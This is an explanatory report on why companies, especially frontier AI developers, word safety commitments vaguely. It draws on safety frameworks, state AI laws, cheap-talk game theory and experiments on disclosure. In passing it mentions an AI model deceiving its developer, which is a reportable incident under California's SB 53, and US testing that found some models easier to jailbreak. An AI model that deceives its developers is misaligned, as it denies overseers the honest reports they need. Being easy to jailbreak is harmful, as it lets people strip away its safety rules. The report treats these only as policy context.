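# Strategic ambiguity and the incentives behind vague corporate commitments

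## What makes a corporate commitment vague

Strategic ambiguity is wording that a speaker deliberately leaves open to interpretation because doing so benefits the speaker. Diplomats, politicians and companies all use it, and companies do so most visibly in their commitments. A commitment here means a company's public statement that it will or will not do something, whether or not anyone can enforce it. If a manufacturer promises to close a particular coal boiler by June 2027, anyone with access to the site can check in July whether it has. If it promises to cut its emissions "substantially", someone has to decide how big a cut is substantial before anyone can check, and the manufacturer would probably prefer to decide that itself.

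Companies word commitments vaguely for several reasons, not all of them deceptive. The writer may not yet know enough to be exact, or may have copied the wording from another company's document. The wording may also be the only version that two disagreeing departments would both accept. Or the company may want credit for making a promise without having to keep it. Outsiders have difficulty telling which reason applies because all four can produce the same sentence. Developers of advanced AI have put a good deal of their safety policy into sentences of this kind, so the reason for the vagueness matters.

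### Safety frameworks and the laws that require them

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its models, such as the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. Frameworks typically set thresholds, which are levels of model capability at which the company will add stronger safeguards or stop.

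Anthropic published the first frontier AI safety policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research group GovAI, that eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies. These policies normally include promises to stop. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists promises to stop deploying models and to stop developing them if dangerous capabilities appear before the safeguards are ready.

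Safety frameworks were voluntary in the United States until California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois's governor signed a bill modeled on the other two on July 6, 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) covers those three states. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts were pending in June. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compared the state bills with European rules and industry proposals and found that, at their core, all of them have the developer write and publish a safety framework, assess the risks and take steps to reduce them.

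The laws are much less definite about how exact the framework has to be. Under California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework has to describe how the developer defines its thresholds, but the developer still chooses them. A year later, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) listed the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California makes as it puts the law into effect. So the state can hold a company to its framework, but how much that constrains the company depends on how specific the framework is.

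Anthropic now makes promises in two documents. It published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and describes it as the one that serves SB 53 and other legal requirements, while the Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Anyone who quotes an Anthropic promise needs to know which document it comes from.

### Ambiguity, vagueness, generality and conditionality

People call a promise vague or ambiguous for at least four different reasons, and the reasons have different remedies.

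A phrase is ambiguous if it has two or more separate meanings. Adams Drafting's *Sources of Uncertainty in Contract Language*, a post by the contract specialist Ken Adams, gives the example of a 1960 American case over whether an order for "chickens" meant young chickens or chickens of any age. A newer example comes from AI safety frameworks. In February 2026 Anthropic set a threshold for models that could speed up AI research, which it defined as fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the overall pace at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. Researchers who were short of computing power might do twice as much work without doubling the pace of improvement. In April Anthropic reworded the policy to make clear that it meant the overall pace.

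A vague term has one meaning with an unclear boundary, so some cases neither clearly fall under it nor clearly fall outside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) uses the example of a heap: no single grain of wheat seems to make the difference between a few grains and a heap. "Too dangerous" is vague in the same way. A model in training gets slightly more capable each day, and no single day's progress seems to make it too dangerous. A company that has promised to stop at "too dangerous" can therefore continue training each day without clearly breaking its promise, and may end up with a model that it would have refused to build at the start.

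The merchant who wrote "chickens" can say which kind he meant without stretching the word, but a speaker can't settle a borderline case that way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, a speaker can't make "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen just by intending it, and someone who draws the line there is stretching the word. By the same reasoning, a company that announces a year later that "too dangerous" meant a score above 60 percent on some test has made a new promise, even if it calls the change a clarification.

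More evidence can settle some borderline cases. The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a mother who can't tell by looking whether her son is obese, so she calculates his body mass index. The entry contrasts her case with questions that no inquiry could settle. AI safety involves a mix of both kinds. One of Anthropic's earlier thresholds was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work, which sounds fairly precise. In a February 2026 note on its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic judged that the model fell short of this threshold, but added that ruling it out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than the company would like. Better tests would presumably resolve part of that doubt, but they can't settle what "fully automate" covers.

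Vagueness has legitimate uses. Adams Drafting treats it as the one source of uncertainty in contracts that isn't inherently harmful. Drafters write "reasonable efforts" or "promptly" when they can't foresee events well enough to set an exact rule. If a contract dispute reaches court, a judge asks what a reasonable person would take the phrase to mean, but a voluntary framework usually has nobody in that role. Williams and Freund complain that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Anthropic would presumably judge most of its own borderline cases too.

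Generality is easy to mistake for vagueness, and in everyday English "vague" often means "general". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of someone with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto who announces a visit to "one of my sisters". The sentence is clear, even though it doesn't specify which sister. "We test every model before release" is also general, because it doesn't specify which tests or how hard they are, but a single untested release would break it. Careful people have a good reason to speak generally, because the more specific a claim is, the less likely it is to be true.

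A commitment can also be conditional, meaning the duty is clear but applies only if something else happens. Anthropic's framework used to imply that the company would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable, a promise it dropped in February 2026. Williams and Freund point to an "escape clause" in a footnote. In the 2023 version, the clause covered only an extreme emergency. The second version broadened it, saying that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people had still taken the promise to pause as binding. Unclear wording had little to do with that, since the footnote stated the condition.

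The phrase "strategic ambiguity" does not distinguish between these four devices. American policy on Taiwan goes by that name, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats that policy as a case of being non-specific, and Adams Drafting suspects that lawyers who talk about "creative ambiguity" really mean vagueness. Because the name is established and convenient, this report uses it for any of the four devices when a speaker uses one deliberately for their own benefit.

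### The parts of a promise

A corporate promise has up to five parts, each of which can be precise or vague: the trigger that sets it off, the action, the person responsible, the date, and the exit, meaning any circumstance that releases the company. The promise's precision depends on how narrowly the text defines the first four. The exit is a separate matter because even an exactly worded one can release the company from most of what it promised.

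A single document can be precise in some parts and vague in others. SB 53, in the text archived by AGORA, requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. This specifies the action, the responsible party and the deadline, but what counts as an incident is less precise. One type of incident is a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", and people will disagree about what "materially" means. The law also requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and update them "as appropriate", which lets developers largely decide for themselves what they must do each year.

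### One promise at four levels of precision

Suppose a frontier developer wants to promise that it will halt training if a model becomes too dangerous. The four versions of that promise below are invented, including the test and the 60 percent score.

- Version 1: "We will halt training if a model becomes too dangerous."
- Version 2: "We will halt training of any model that could seriously help someone make a biological weapon."
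- Version 3: "If a model scores above 60 percent on our published biological-weapons test, our chief safety officer will halt its training until the safeguards on our published list are in place."
- Version 4: "We will give every model in training our published biological-weapons test every three months. If one scores above 60 percent, our chief safety officer will halt its training within 48 hours, until an outside auditor confirms that the safeguards on our published list are in place. The board may lift the halt early only if a rival has released a model above that score without those safeguards, and must publish its vote within seven days."

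Now suppose that various things happen.

| Later event | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chief executive says in public that a model is too dangerous because of its skill at hacking. It scores 40 percent on the biological test, and training goes on. | Broken | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| A model scores 64 percent. The company adds no safeguards and trains it to the planned end, two months later. | Unclear | Unclear | Broken | Broken |
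| A model scores 64 percent. The officer halts training after five days, and an auditor confirms the safeguards before it restarts. | Kept | Kept | Kept | Broken, by three days |
| A model scores 55 percent and training goes on. Outside researchers then show that it could already walk an amateur through making a deadly pathogen. | Broken, on almost any reading | Broken | Kept | Kept |
| A model scores 64 percent and the officer halts training at once. A rival has released a model at 70 percent without safeguards, so the board restarts training the next day and publishes its vote. | Unclear | Unclear | Broken | Kept, through the exit |

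Version 1 is vague but still has content, because vague words have clear cases as well as borderline ones. A chief executive who called a model too dangerous and kept training it would clearly break the commitment. But the company controls whether anyone hears such an admission. Under Version 3, a company that kept training would have to explain away a number.

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed model evaluations three days after the three-month interval in its policy ran out. It said it had used the extra days to improve the testing, and it lengthened the interval to six months. If the policy had only required evaluations "regularly", there would have been no specific deadline to miss. Exact wording makes small lapses visible, including ones that probably did no harm, so a company that expects to be embarrassed by them has a reason to write vaguely even if it intends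 to behave well.

An exact trigger can still miss dangerous models. California's SB 53, for example, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell outside that definition, although US government testing had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak (trick out of their safety rules) than similar American models. More efficient training could put other capable models below the threshold too. The law allows for this by requiring California's Department of Technology to reassess the definition every year, starting by January 2027.

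Version 4 is the most precise of the four, but it lets the company continue training in the case shown in the last row, while Version 3 does not. Outsiders can tell more easily what would break a precise promise, but a precise promise doesn't necessarily demand more of the company.

### Where loose wording comes from

Version 1 could have come about in any of the four ways. Whoever wrote it may not have known what test result would show real danger. Leaving the commitment open would then reflect honest uncertainty, and pretending to know more causes its own problems. Anthropic's early policy, for example, called for evaluations with a sixfold safety margin for scaling up a model, a more exact figure than the science supported. By October 2024, Anthropic was conceding that its techniques couldn't predict such a margin with confidence, and that in one area it had relied on observation and rough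 predictions.

Habit is probably an underrated cause of vagueness. In *Dysfunction in Contract Drafting*, Adams describes the pari passu clause (Latin for "equally, at the same time"), which drafters began putting into government bond contracts over a hundred years ago and which became standard. No evidence from the time shows what it was for, and lawyers interviewed about it could offer only unsubstantiated explanations. Many AI companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so they could easily copy a vague phrase without deliberately choosing it.

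Compromise also makes commitments vague. According to CSIS, a duty to hire outside evaluators was added to SB 53 in July 2025 but dropped from the final text, which only requires developers to disclose whether they used any. A company's safety staff and sales staff might similarly fight over Version 3 and settle for Version 1, and rivals who draft a joint pledge have more people to satisfy.

The remaining explanation is that the vagueness is intentional. Adams Drafting doubts that many lawyers plant double meanings in contracts on purpose, and thinks the practice is less common than lawyers imagine. This is some reassurance, but the other party to a contract reads the draft, bargains over it and can sue, whereas the public does none of that before a company posts a promise on its website. The website's wording alone doesn't show whether a developer is being deliberately vague. A developer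 with Version 3 in an internal memo and Version 1 on its website very likely would be, while one with nothing better than Version 1 in its own files might just be unsure.

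## Why vague messages survive when talk is free

When a developer posts "We will halt training if a model becomes too dangerous" on its website, economists call the message cheap talk because it costs almost nothing to send, binds no one, and can't be verified. A careless company can post the same sentence as a careful one, so readers are sometimes wise to ignore it. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a firm that asks job applicants how good they are. Everyone says "good", so the firm learns nothing. But cheap talk can be informative when the speaker and listener want exactly the same outcome. Many speakers and listeners have interests that only partly align, and *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that in those cases some information gets through, but only in coarse form.

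### A speaker with a bias

Their model has a sender, who knows some fact, and a receiver, who doesn't. The fact is a number, called the state. The sender sends a message about the state, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The receiver wants the action to match the state, while the sender wants the action to exceed the state by an amount b, called the bias. Both know this.

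Suppose the sender is a frontier developer and the state is how much it would really give up for safety, from 0 for nothing to 1 for its best-selling product. The receiver is a government deciding how far to trust the company to police itself. The government wants to grant exactly the trust the company deserves, and the company wants slightly more, by an amount b. In the simplest version, which *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) also uses, the government starts out regarding every state from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the state is θ and the government grants trust a, the government's payoff is −(θ − a)² and the company's is −(θ + b − a)², so each side loses the square of the distance between a and its own ideal.

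A company with a bias of b = 0.05 wants the government to believe a number 0.05 above the true one. If the government believes any number it hears, a company at 0.60 will say 0.65. Once the government learns to subtract 0.05, the company will say 0.70. Exact numbers can't stay believable, however small the bias, because the company always gains by exaggerating slightly.

Coarse messages can stay believable because a company that wants to exaggerate has to jump to the next message up, which may earn it more trust than it wants. The government answers each message with the midpoint of the range of states that the message covers. A company on the boundary between two ranges must find both messages equally good, so its ideal answer has to lie halfway between the government's two answers. If the boundary is x, the lower range has width w and the upper range has width v, then the answers are x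 − w/2 and x + v/2, and their average is x + (v − w)/4. This average must equal the company's ideal, x + b, where b is its bias, so v = w + 4b. Each range must therefore be wider than the one below it by four times the bias.

With b = 0.05, each range is 0.2 wider than the last. Three ranges fit between 0 and 1 if their widths are about 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, which puts the boundaries near 0.133 and 0.467. A fourth range doesn't fit, because the extra widths alone would come to 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2. So the company can send at most three different messages that the government has reason to believe. The wording in this table is invented.

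| What the company says | Its true willingness to bear costs | Trust it receives |
|---|---|---|
| "We do what is cheap" | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| "We will accept some costs" | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 |
| "Safety comes first" | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

A company at 0.10 would like trust of 0.15. The bottom message leaves it 0.083 short, but the middle one would overshoot by 0.150, so it tells the truth. (In 2021 Kono and Kandori corrected errors in the 1982 proof that such equilibria exist. The theorem itself stands.)

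The strongest claim is the least informative. "Safety comes first" covers more than half of all possible states, from a company that would accept moderate costs to one that would give up nearly everything. The most committed company can't set itself apart with stronger words, because slightly less committed companies would use them too. When a company admits that it would give up little, the government learns almost exactly where it stands.

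A larger bias allows fewer messages. At b = 0.1 only two can work, with the boundary at 0.3. At b = 1/4 the second range would have to be 1.0 wider than the first, which leaves no room for a first range. At that bias or above, the company's messages convey no information. Even with a small bias, three messages is the most that can work, and talk may convey less. If the government ignores everything it hears, the company has no reason to speak informatively, and the government is then right to ignore it. Lecture notes from Columbia University call this kind of outcome babbling.

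Vague messages hurt the company as well as the government. With three messages, the government's average squared error is about 0.016, against 0.083 if it learns nothing. Blume and colleagues show that the company's expected payoff equals the government's minus b², so anything that informs the government better on average also helps the company. If the company could commit to a way of reporting before learning its own state, it would choose to be exact and believed, but without that commitment its messages are coarse because nobody would have reason to believe exact ones.

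### Where the comparison with a developer strains

The company in this example wants only limited trust. At a state of 0.5 it would like 0.55, so 0.733 is too much. Some real companies may also want limited trust, since a government that trusts a developer too much might rely on it to halt a product that the developer doesn't intend to halt. But if a company always wanted more trust, whatever its real attitude to safety, the government could learn as little from its statements as an employer can from the job applicant's. That seems the more realistic case for much corporate publicity.

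Crawford and Sobel also assume that the sender knows the state. A company is made up of people who disagree, and it may not find out what it would give up for safety until a rival is about to overtake it. It also writes for investors, staff and customers as well as governments, and they don't all want to hear the same thing. Its talk isn't always free either, so the model fits Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy better than the compliance framework that SB 53 requires the company to follow.

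### Silence about facts that a company could prove

Companies can prove some of what they say. If an outside laboratory has tested a developer's safeguards, the developer can publish the score and let the laboratory confirm it. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk from this kind of communication, in which the sender can withhold information but can't lie. Grossman and Milgrom each analyzed communication of this second kind in 1981 and reached a much more hopeful conclusion.

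Suppose the laboratory gives whole-number scores from 0 to 5, with 5 the best. A developer with a 5 will publish it. Readers then know that a silent developer has at most a 4, so a developer with a 4 publishes too, to avoid being taken for something worse. The same reasoning applies to a 3, then a 2, then a 1, until only a developer with a 0 has nothing to gain from publishing. Economists call this process unravelling. Skeptical readers can apply the same logic to vague claims. They take "at least 2" to mean 2, because a developer with a 3 would have said "at least 3". If every reader reasoned this way, developers could not hide bad news through silence or vague wording.

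Evidently many readers don't assume the worst when a company is silent. *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) cites research on salad dressings, whose makers don't volunteer the fat content when it is high, and on films, which studios avoid showing to critics before release if the quality is low. The unravelling stops when enough readers assume that a silent company is about average. It can also stop when readers can't be sure the company has a result to hide, because a developer that never ran the test is silent too. SB 53's disclosure rule on outside evaluators would be largely pointless if everyone already took silence to mean that a developer hadn't used any.

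### Vague messages in the laboratory

Deversi and colleagues tested the argument on 158 people in Munich in 2017. Each participant played 15 rounds, always as a sender or always as a receiver, with a randomly chosen partner each time. The sender saw a number from 0 to 5, each equally likely, and earned more the higher the receiver guessed. The receiver earned more the closer the guess was to the truth. Senders could not lie. In the precise version of the game (78 people), they could reveal the exact number or say nothing. In the flexible version (80 people), they could also give any range that contained the number.

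Given that freedom, senders with a 2 or more most often named a range from their true number up to 5, much as a college ranked tenth calls itself a "top 10" college. Those with a 0 or a 1 most often said nothing. The researchers classed 57 percent of receivers as sophisticated, meaning they assumed the lowest number in a range. The rest, classed as naive, guessed the middle, so a sender with a 2 who said "2 to 5" could get them to guess 3.5. On a scale where 0 is the bottom of each range and 1 is the top, guesses after a vague message or silence averaged about 0.25, while the true values averaged 0.13.

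Requiring precision helped the naive receivers but made senders say less. Senders disclosed something in 51.5 percent of cases, compared with 75 percent when they could be vague. Almost no senders with a 0 or a 1 disclosed their number, while 40 percent of those with a 2 did. Some receivers then misread senders' silence instead of their vague messages.

Across all receivers, the gain in accuracy from precision was not statistically significant. It became significant when the researchers kept only the 70 percent of cases in which senders had behaved as the theory predicts. They chose that restriction after the fact, which weakens the evidence, although a company with lawyers and a press office probably resembles the skilled senders more than the confused ones. Receivers also improved with practice because they saw the true number after every round, and people who read safety frameworks seldom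 get such feedback.

Some organizations already impose this kind of precision. Stiftung Warentest, Germany's main tester of consumer products, gives each product an exact mark and a verbal grade such as "very good", and forbids companies from advertising the grade without the mark.

The analysis changes when senders can lie. In *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth*, Serra Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2010) had pairs of people play a game about contributing to a shared project. The leader, who moved first, knew whether the project's value was low, intermediate or high, but the follower didn't. At the intermediate value, both players did better if both contributed than if neither did, but each was tempted to let the other contribute alone. A leader who revealed that value risked losing the follower's contribution.

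When leaders had to state an exact value, they often lied by exaggerating it. When they could be vague, they sent vague messages at the intermediate value but not at the high one. An alert follower could have worked out the truth from this, since a leader with good news had no reason to be vague. But followers didn't seem to notice. They ignored the messages, and contributions still held up.

Wood (2022), in *Communication-Enhancing Vagueness*, found something similar in an experiment based on the biased-sender game. Senders were more accurate overall, and receivers trusted them more, when senders could use imprecise messages as well as precise ones. Wood explains this partly by the behavior of moderately honest people, who might exaggerate if forced to name a number but would settle for a true but vague statement if allowed to.

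These findings are reasonably consistent. Insisting on an exact answer protects naive readers when someone can check the claim, as with a test score, but may just produce exaggerated figures when nobody can, as with a company's devotion to safety.

### Lipman's puzzle

The messages so far have been coarse but not vague, because ranges like "between 0.467 and 1" and "2 to 5" have exact endpoints. Words like "tall" have no exact cutoff. The economist Barton Lipman has been asking since 1999 why people use such words, and the whole abstract of Lipman (2025), *Why is Language Vague?*, is "I don't know."

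Lipman supposes that speaker and listener want the same thing. In his example, one colleague describes Mr. X to another, who must pick him out from two other people at the airport. The speaker has only two words, and the listener can see who is taller than whom but can't measure anyone. The best plan is to use one word for anyone above the median height and the other for anyone below it. The listener approaches the tallest person on hearing the first word and the shortest on hearing the second. If all heights are equally likely, this works 58 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for a random guess.

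A vague cutoff can't work better than the best sharp one. A speaker who sometimes calls a man of middling height tall and sometimes doesn't is in effect choosing at random among several sharp cutoffs. The result is the average of what those cutoffs would achieve, which can't be better than the best of them. By the same argument, if a developer and a regulator both sincerely want dangerous training to stop, "too dangerous" should never serve them better than a well-chosen number.

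Lipman argues that even a speaker who doesn't know the height could give exact odds instead of a vague description. Similarly, a developer that doesn't know where danger begins could announce that it puts the chance of serious harm at 30 percent. But real people often have no such number in their heads. Lipman thinks the central problem is that people have a vague view of the world, which standard game theory has no good way to represent. Lipman takes it for granted that vague words are useful, and so concludes from the theorem that the models are missing something.

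Égré and Spector argue in *Explaining vague language* (2024) that a vague word can give the listener strictly more information than a precise one. Lipman replies that this depends on the speaker finding it harder to state the odds directly. That may well be the case for a safety team arguing over an unfamiliar risk. Vagueness can also help when there are many listeners. *Vagueness, Ambiguity, and the Cost of Mutual Understanding* describes situations in which a group does better if its members act differently from one another, which can happen when each reads the same message differently. In an experiment, people communicated vaguely more often when it helped the group.

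### How a little noise can help

Vagueness is also useful when the sender and receiver have conflicting interests. Blume and colleagues retell an example from the game theorist Roger Myerson, in which the sender can communicate only by a carrier pigeon that gets lost half the time. The sender releases the pigeon in one of two situations and stays silent in the other. If the pigeon arrives, the receiver knows which situation it is. If it doesn't, the receiver can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent, so silence doesn't reveal the other situation. In Myerson's game, this uncertainty makes communication possible where a reliable messenger would have been useless, and both players gain.

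*Noisy talk* shows that occasional errors in transmission can make a biased company's messages more informative. With b = 0.1 and no noise, the company can send two believable messages, and the government's average squared error is 0.0308. If one message in 126 is replaced by a random one, the company can send three believable messages, with boundaries at 0.04 and 0.32. Because the lowest message might be a mistake, the government responds to it with trust of 0.10, well above the 0.02 that a company in that range deserves on average. A frank admission therefore does less damage to the company's trust, so more companies are willing to make one. The average squared error falls to 0.0300.

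This is a gain of less than 3 percent, and it requires the least committed companies to scatter their statements over almost every available wording. Noise helps more when the bias is large. When b is between 1/4 and 1/2, noisy messages can convey some information even though reliable ones convey none.

*Intentional Vagueness* (Blume and Board, 2008) treats the noise as error in how readers interpret a message, and the error follows a bell curve. The model has two kinds of sender, which could stand for a committed company and an uncommitted one, and messages run from 0 to 1. The committed company always sends 1. If interests are closely aligned, the uncommitted company sends 0, which makes it as easy to identify as possible. With a bias of 1/2, a moderate amount of noise and three in four companies committed, it sends about 0.26, which readers will more often mistake for the committed company's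 message. In the stable equilibria, its message moves closer to 1 as the bias grows. So language that people can misread may allow some communication where there would otherwise be none, but it also gives a biased speaker a reason to be vaguer than necessary.

Lipman accepts that noise can help when interests conflict, but points out that this doesn't explain vagueness between people who agree. A later model by Blume and Board comes closer to explaining it. In their model, the listener doesn't know which words the speaker has available, so can't tell how much of a loose message comes from the facts and how much from a limited vocabulary. Someone who reads "seriously help" in a safety framework likewise can't tell whether the developer chose the phrase over a sharper one or had no sharper one to use.

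### Reporting a fact and promising an act

All these senders describe something that is already true when they speak, whereas a commitment concerns a decision the company has yet to make. A developer can show an auditor a test score but not next year's decision, so it can't set itself apart from its rivals by proving that it will halt. It can only report what it intends now, and the promise may still fail even if that report is accurate. Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause may have fairly described what its leaders meant to do when they made it.

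Exact wording also becomes riskier over time. Nobody can check a statement about a company's attitude, however exactly it is worded. A promise to halt within 48 hours of a score above 60 percent can't be checked on the day the company makes it either, but it can be once a model scores 64 percent. A company that isn't sure it will want to halt therefore has a reason to leave out the number. A company that does want to halt, but worries that it will be tempted not to, has a reason to include the number, because the promise makes halting more likely if breaking it would harm the company enough.

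## One text for several audiences

Crawford and Sobel's model has one receiver, but a company's website has many readers, who hope to find different things there. Precise wording would disappoint some of them, while vaguer wording may let each find something to like. Scholars have disagreed since the 1980s about whether organizations benefit from this vagueness.

### Ambiguity as competent communication

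The communication scholar Eric Eisenberg made the case for ambiguity in 1984. He thought clarity, which most teachers of organizational communication encouraged, was the wrong standard for judging whether people communicate well. People at work have several goals at once, and these often conflict. A manager who must announce a reorganization, keep the goodwill of the people affected and leave room to change the plan may do better with a vague memo than with an exact one.

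Ambiguity can produce what Eisenberg calls "unified diversity", in which people with different aims endorse one text because each can read their own aim into it. It also makes change easier, because an organization that has described its purpose loosely can do something new without contradicting itself. Ambiguity protects people who are already trusted, because readers interpret a vague message by what they already think of the speaker. A trusted leader therefore gets the benefit of the doubt and can later deny having meant an interpretation that turned out badly. Colleagues can also stay on good terms, since nobody has to say which meaning they intended.

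These benefits may go mostly to whoever is in charge. *Ambiguous Communication*, a research summary from the Institute for Public Relations, describes a 1996 case study that raised this worry about a small design company. Employees may not feel free to act on their own reading of vague instructions when their boss wrote them, even though the vagueness is supposed to encourage many viewpoints.

### What happened when organizations tried it

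For *Strategic ambiguity as a rhetorical resource for enabling multiple interests*, Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010) followed a British business school for three years as it tried to become more "international". They held 34 interviews with members of the committee in charge, sat in on meetings and collected more than 1,000 pages of material.

People at the school broadly supported the goal but meant different things by it. Senior academics took it to mean publishing in international journals, which they already did, so they saw no need to change. Junior academics thought making the school international would help their careers, but they were too busy with research to work on it. Administrators wanted student exchanges. Senior managers wanted a reputation abroad, especially full approval from an international accrediting agency, which had withheld it partly because the teaching wasn't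 international enough.

The vague goal prevented conflict, as Eisenberg might have predicted, but it also gave people a reason to leave the work to others. Managers struggled to expand teaching exchanges even though they offered academics extra pay to take part, and some academics resented the offer. One administrator compared the job to banging one's head against a brick wall.

The school acted together only when its goal briefly became narrow. Before the accreditors' visit in 2005, the dean emailed staff a "hymn sheet" of points to make, and the organizers held rehearsals. When academics talked too much about their research, a coach steered them back to teaching. The school won its accreditation and turned to a national research assessment, but each group kept its own idea of "international". The vagueness had helped in one way, because academics could adopt the accreditors' definition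 for the visit without giving up their own. But Jarzabkowski and colleagues describe what the staff did as ceremonial. This is only one school, and a university department is harder to direct than most companies. Still, a developer's safety and sales teams could similarly agree on "responsible development" and then continue as before.

New Zealand's public science funding agency used vagueness more deliberately. It had to satisfy competing groups during a major restructuring. Leitch and Davenport applied Eisenberg's theory to the agency in *Strategic ambiguity in communicating public sector change* (2002) and returned to the case in 2005. According to *Strategic ambiguity*, by Selivanovskikh, Giardino and colleagues, the agency let research institutes reinterpret its funding guidelines to fit national economic priorities, which encouraged them to take ownership and innovate. Universities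 opposed the reforms because they feared for their academic freedom.

Selivanovskikh and colleagues reviewed 22 empirical studies in 2025, and the benefits they report tend to come early. Vague wording attracts more participants and produces temporary agreement, but it can lead to mistrust and inconsistent action if nobody clarifies it. In one hospital merger, ambiguity reduced conflict at first but later frustrated people who wanted to know how the hospital would divide its resources. The review covers only studies that use Eisenberg's approach to ambiguity, so it can't show how often organizations do better by being clear from the start.

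### Speaking in public and in private

In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) asked when a sender with two listeners can be believed. The sender knows which of two situations is true, and each listener chooses between two actions. Each listener's choice affects the sender but not the other listener. The sender can talk to the listeners separately or together.

Suppose a developer knows whether it would slow down if its rivals agreed to. Officials will treat it as a partner if they think it would, and investors will give it more money if they think it wouldn't. Either kind of developer would like both the partnership and the money, but one that would slow down gains more from officials, whose help it needs to arrange a joint slowdown, while one that wouldn't gains more from investors, whose money it needs for the race. The numbers below are invented, on the assumption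 that listeners believe what they hear.

| The developer's real plan | What it says | Gain from officials | Gain from investors | Total if both are listening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It would slow | "We would slow" | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| It would slow | "We wouldn't slow" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| It wouldn't slow | "We would slow" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| It wouldn't slow | "We wouldn't slow" | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Both kinds of developer would say "We would slow" if only officials were listening and the opposite if only investors were, so neither audience would learn anything from a private statement. When both audiences are listening, each kind of developer does best by telling the truth, because a lie that gains 1 from one audience loses 3 from the other. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. One of their examples is a firm that wants bond raters to think it is doing well and its union to think it is doing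 badly.

A second audience can also prevent honest communication. Suppose a developer knows whether its new model is dangerous, and gains 2 if officials know the truth, whatever it is. It would tell them privately. But suppose it also gains 3 if investors think the model is safe. If the model is dangerous, the developer gains 2 by admitting this in public and 3 by hiding it. So it would hide the danger, and officials would have no reason to believe a public assurance that a model was safe. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, and suggest that treaty negotiations held entirely in public might produce only posturing.

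If the investors' reaction were worth only 1, the developer would admit the danger publicly, and investors would learn something it would never have told them honestly in private. So the case for letting developers report dangers to a government in confidence depends on how badly they expect everyone else to react.

In this model, a sender that can be honest with each listener separately can always be honest with both together. That result depends on the model having only two situations. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, found that with three kinds of sender, private talk can be informative even when no public statement is credible.

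In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov (2010) tested the theory on 48 Princeton students. Senders had two possible messages, so a sender who ignored the facts would tell the truth about half the time. In the mutual-discipline game, senders told the truth 43 percent of the time to one listener alone and 63 percent to the other alone, but 94 percent when they addressed both. In the subversion game, truth-telling fell from 97 percent in private to 80 percent in public. The listener whose interests matched the sender's acted on 97 percent of messages in private but only 22 percent in public, a much bigger drop than the senders' behavior justified.

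Listeners seemed to think mainly about their own relationship with the sender. In another game, a friendly listener's presence kept the sender honest in 92 percent of public messages, yet the listener with opposed interests acted on only 17 percent of them. Listeners improved with practice, but the experiment suggests that a company can be honest in public, for good reasons, and still not persuade an audience that expects to have opposing interests.

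A sender may prefer to keep quiet even when the audience would believe the truth. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who knows which of two employees will get a promotion. If the boss tells them, the loser leaves, but if the boss reveals nothing, both may stay because each thinks their chance of promotion is good enough.

The developer in the table is in the same position if officials will treat it as a partner, and investors will fund it, unless they learn a reason not to. A statement that fits both plans then earns the developer 4, compared with 3 for the truth. The total is 3 + 1 if the developer would slow and 1 + 3 if it wouldn't. This works even if both audiences know that they learn nothing from the statement, as long as each will do what the developer wants without knowing more.

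### The statements about slowing down

In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote publicly about slowing AI development. Anthropic's post, *When AI builds itself*, discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve other AI systems without human involvement. The company wrote that everyone would benefit from having a way "to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". News outlets around the world reported that Anthropic was urging a global pause. About a week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Jakub Pachocki, who leads its work on self-improving AI, wrote that an international organization should make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed".

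ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* pointed out that neither company had called for a pause. ControlAI, which campaigns for an international ban on superintelligent AI, thinks the companies were vague on purpose. In its view, they signal concern to worried employees, politicians and members of the public, signal ambition to investors and technology enthusiasts, and commit to nothing. It notes that both companies were much clearer about their plans to automate AI research.

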